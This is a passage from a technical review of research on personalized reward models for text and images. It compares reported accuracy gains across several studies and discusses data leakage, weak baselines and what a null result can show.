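The error doesn't fully explain the published figures. The shared model in Bose and colleagues' comparison used the same features, so it should also have been able to detect the brackets, yet it scored only 62.5%. Eldagla and colleagues report that, in private correspondence, LoRe's developers attributed the discrepancy to this error. Until somebody reruns the original experiment with corrected data, the 71.0% is not good evidence for personal weights.

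LoRe's other test on real people has a different weakness, which is that LoRe may have been ahead partly because the shared model had too little data. In this test, 40 paid workers judged pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 training pairs from each of 20 workers, LoRe scored 65.6% and the shared model 60.0%. With 150 pairs each, the scores were 66.5% and 63.7%, so the lead halved. The shared model had 4,096 weights to fit to 2,000 or 3,000 pairs, and it was still improving quickly.

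### Personal taste in pictures

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, found large gains for images. Their data come from Pick-a-Pic, a web application where people type a prompt and choose between two generated pictures. They took the 631 users with the most choices, held out 50 choices from each, and trained on the rest. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 pictures with about 512 attributes, such as art style and mood. The researchers compressed the attributes into 50 features and trained a network to score any picture on them. They split each person's 50 feature weights into a shared part and a personal deviation with a ridge penalty, as in the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model.

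The table shows the percentage of held-out choices each version predicted correctly. In the versions with retrained features, the researchers alternated between updating people's weights and updating the network that scores the pictures.

| Version | People with 31–60 training pairs | All 631 people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal weights, mixed effects, retrained features | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Personal weights, separate fits, retrained features | 76.4 | 76.7 |
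| Personal weights, mixed effects, fixed features | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Personal weights, separate fits, fixed features | 74.7 | 74.0 |
| One universal set of weights, retrained features | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| One universal set of weights, fixed features | 65.1 | 65.9 |

Bai and colleagues divided people into four groups by how many training pairs each person had. Personal weights beat universal ones by 5.5 to 7.9 points in every group, including the one with only 11–20 pairs per person.

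Fitting the shared weights and each person's deviations together in a mixed-effects model added little over fitting them separately. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for people with 21–30 pairs and 0.7 for those with 31–60, with no improvement for those with 11–20. But the separate fits also pull each person toward a previously estimated population vector, so the study compares two forms of partial pooling and doesn't include a version without any pooling.

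Weak shrinkage also worked better than strong shrinkage. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% with a penalty of 0.03, which corresponds to a between-person variance of about 17 for each weight. It fell to 74.7% with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a variance of 0.5. In Eldagla and colleagues' search, by contrast, the strongest penalty performed best.

If people with 11–20 choices really gained 5.5 points, their tastes must differ a lot. Under the assumptions of the table of expected gains, even a model that recovered half of the variance in personal tastes would gain that much only if those tastes varied more than the shared reward gaps. With fewer than 20 choices spread over 50 features, a model will often recover less than half.

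Another possible explanation is that Bai and colleagues split each person's choices by pair, and don't report keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in either the training or the test data. In the Pick-a-Pic application, the chosen picture stays on the screen and a new one replaces the rejected one, so a picture can win several times in a row. If some of these pairs are in the training data and others in the test data, a person's weights can learn to favour that picture. Universal weights can't do this nearly as well, because they have to fit everyone's pictures at once.

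The study doesn't test one person's weights on another's choices, which would be quick because the weights already exist. That test wouldn't settle the question of repeated pictures, since a stranger's weights would not have learned them either, so a separate check for repeated pictures is also necessary.

Bai and colleagues also used the personal rewards to steer an image generator. GPT-5.5 read ten of each user's real choices, wrote a profile of the user's taste, and judged whether a new steered picture or the generator's ordinary output fitted the profile better. It chose the steered picture in 63.0% of comparisons. Four general measures of picture quality showed no consistent improvement, so steering did not simply make all pictures better. But Bai and colleagues did not steer the generator with the universal weights or another user's weights, and comparing against either would have been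 a fairer test of personalization.

### Personalized reward models for text

Much of the evidence for per-user text models, like CODuel's, comes from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues tested their reward features on 500 simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer. Their method could adapt to a new person with 30 examples, and its advantage over a shared model grew as tastes became more varied. To better approximate real people, they then used eight or ten published reward models as stand-ins for users. These models tend to agree, so the researchers removed every comparison in which two or fewer disagreed with the majority. Their method matched or beat the shared model in most cases. Personalization should help most on the remaining comparisons, so these results don't show how often it would help in ordinary use.

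Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. Only the Reddit summary data, limited to the five workers who had judged the most, contained the choices of real individuals. On that dataset, all the methods scored about the same, with or without personalization, except one that put a few of the person's past choices into a language model's prompt, which did worse. Each worker had judged thousands of pairs, so a lack of data can't explain why personalization didn't help. The workers disagreed on 49% of comparisons, but each agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, so personalization had little room to improve predictions.

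On the two synthetic datasets, differences between methods reached 36%. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A shared model failed for this user, but a separate model trained on that user's data worked well.

Dong and colleagues also measured a loss that choice accuracy doesn't capture. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it to one person's preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with agreed answers. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the synthetic datasets but stayed roughly stable after fine-tuning on the Reddit data. They call this drop the "personalization tax". It may come from the fine-tuning rather than the personalization, because training a whole network on any narrow dataset can erase what it learned before. Fitting only a few personal weights on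 frozen features reduces this risk, and a developer can keep the weights on safety features the same for everyone.

The strongest results on real text come from *P-GenRM*. Its reward model is a language model that reads some of a person's past choices, writes a description of the person and a list of criteria, and scores the answers on those criteria. The paper tests it on PersonalRewardBench, which contains conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The benchmark includes only users whose choices looked especially suited to personalization. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly by models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

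| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no information about the person | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| GPO | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary reward model with a written persona | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, one reading of the person's history | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, average of eight readings | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| P-GenRM, histories of eight similar people instead | 66.9 | 57.7 |

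Three existing methods for personal reward models scored 5–10 points lower than the ordinary reward model. One of them, GPO, had adapted best to new simulated users in Dong and colleagues' tests, but that success didn't carry over to real users. Adding a written persona to the ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.4 on PRISM. Neither change is clear evidence of an effect, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6–0.9 on PRISM.

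P-GenRM beat the ordinary reward model by 5.5 and 2.1 points. Part of this gain may come from reasoning in text before scoring, which would help even without any knowledge of the person. The last two rows are better evidence that a person's own history helps. Replacing it with the histories of eight similar people lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 8.1 on PRISM. Less similar people's histories would probably have lowered it more, since these eight were the most similar people available. The comparison is imperfect because the similar people's descriptions may suit their own conversations better than the current prompt. But it is the only evidence among the text studies that a person's own history predicts real choices better than someone else's.

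What people say about themselves also helps predict their choices. In a preliminary test on 15% of the PRISM data, OpenAI's o3 model predicted 62.4% of choices correctly with no information about the person. Adding the person's demographics raised this to 63.3%, and adding their own instructions for how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. Those instructions, their ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity, and an inferred persona together gave 66.2%.

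### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the results on real people's choices. Gains are in percentage points over a model that ignores who is choosing.

| Study and data | Gain over the population model | Gain over another person's |
|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | about 0 | about 0 |
| Dong and colleagues, Reddit summaries | about 0 | not tested |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM as published | 8.5 | not tested |
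| *P-GenRM*, Chatbot Arena and PRISM | 5.5 and 2.1 | 6.7 and 8.1 |
| Bai and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic images | 7.6 | not tested |

The amount of data per person explains little of this pattern. Per-user terms gave a gain of several points on Pick-a-Pic for people with fewer than 20 choices, but no gain on the Reddit summaries for workers with thousands.

The features matter more. Barreto and colleagues took a model trained on pooled choices and, for each simulated person, refitted only its final layer. The refitted models did no better than the shared model, apparently because training without user identifiers had removed the features on which people differ. The method of Eldagla and colleagues also starts from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, so it can recombine that model's features but can't restore information the model has lost. Their simulations didn't test this limit because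 they defined the simulated people's tastes with the same features. Bai and colleagues started instead with a broad list of visual attributes not chosen for their popularity.

P-GenRM also takes the current prompt as input, so it can represent preferences that change with the situation, whereas a single weight per feature would average over those changes.

Per-user terms may also help more with pictures than with text, because people mostly agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one but share no such standard for art. No study here has measured the same people's choices for both.

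Per-user weights could also help because people judge different prompts, even if their tastes are the same. Someone who generates only portraits will get weights that suit portraits. These will predict her choices better than the universal weights or those of someone who generates landscapes, even if the two people would agree about every portrait and every landscape. A population model whose weights depend on the image's subject would do just as well. Separating the two explanations requires several people to judge the same pairs, as the simulated population did in Reward Basis Decomposition.

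A weak baseline can make personal weights look better, as in LoRe's Reddit test. On Pick-a-Pic, Bai and colleagues compared their method only with simpler versions of itself and didn't test how well PickScore, an existing reward model trained on choices from the same dataset, predicts the held-out choices. On PersonalRewardBench, the ordinary reward model beat three personalized methods.

The remaining explanation is leakage from training data into test data, and the brackets in LoRe's code show how large the effect of leakage can be. Repeated pictures are a subtler form of leakage. For their simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues put each prompt entirely in either the training or the test data, because a model could otherwise memorise which answer wins. The gain from PEBS also shrank when Raj held out whole conversations instead of single scores.

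The studies give no good evidence that a short list of personal weights on a standard reward model's features improves predictions of which chat answer a person prefers. The Pick-a-Pic gain is too large to dismiss, but at least part of it could come from repeated prompts. P-GenRM's result suggests that real text data contain some personal signal and that reading a person's history is a better way to find it.

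### What a null result can show

Eldagla and colleagues' result rules out some larger gains from personal weights, but not smaller ones. If personal deviations had a quarter of the variance of the shared gaps, and the data recovered half of the deviations' variance, personal weights would have added 1.2 points and beaten a stranger's weights by more than two points. A gain of that size should have been visible. If the deviations had a tenth of the shared variance, and the data recovered a fifth of the deviations' variance, the gain would have been only 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

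The reported variation of ±0.0019 also understates the uncertainty, because it covers different runs on the same 200 people, and another 200 people could give a different result. Restricting the data to English probably made these people more alike than those in Community Alignment's full sample from five countries.

The study could also have missed a gain for a small minority. If 2% of people gained ten points each and nobody else gained, the average would rise by 0.2 points, too little to notice. Detecting such a gain would require results for each person, with enough test choices per person to distinguish taste from chance.

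Per-user terms can improve predicted probabilities without changing any predicted winner. Log-likelihood on held-out choices would detect such an improvement, and would be a better test of whether the between-person variance is zero. For choosing which answer to show, however, the null result in accuracy is what matters.

The shared model predicts 67% of the Community Alignment choices, but accuracy alone can't show how much room for improvement remains. The other 33% could come from random noise, tastes that the features miss, or differences between people. Showing people some pairs twice, as in a pilot, and measuring how often they repeat their choices would narrow this down. If every choice were equally predictable, a repeat rate of 56% would mean that no model could exceed 67% accuracy, so the shared model would already be as good as possible. With a repeat rate of 80%, a perfect model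 could reach 89%. Comparing the repeat rate with how often two different people agree on the same pair would show how much of the possible improvement comes from differences between people.
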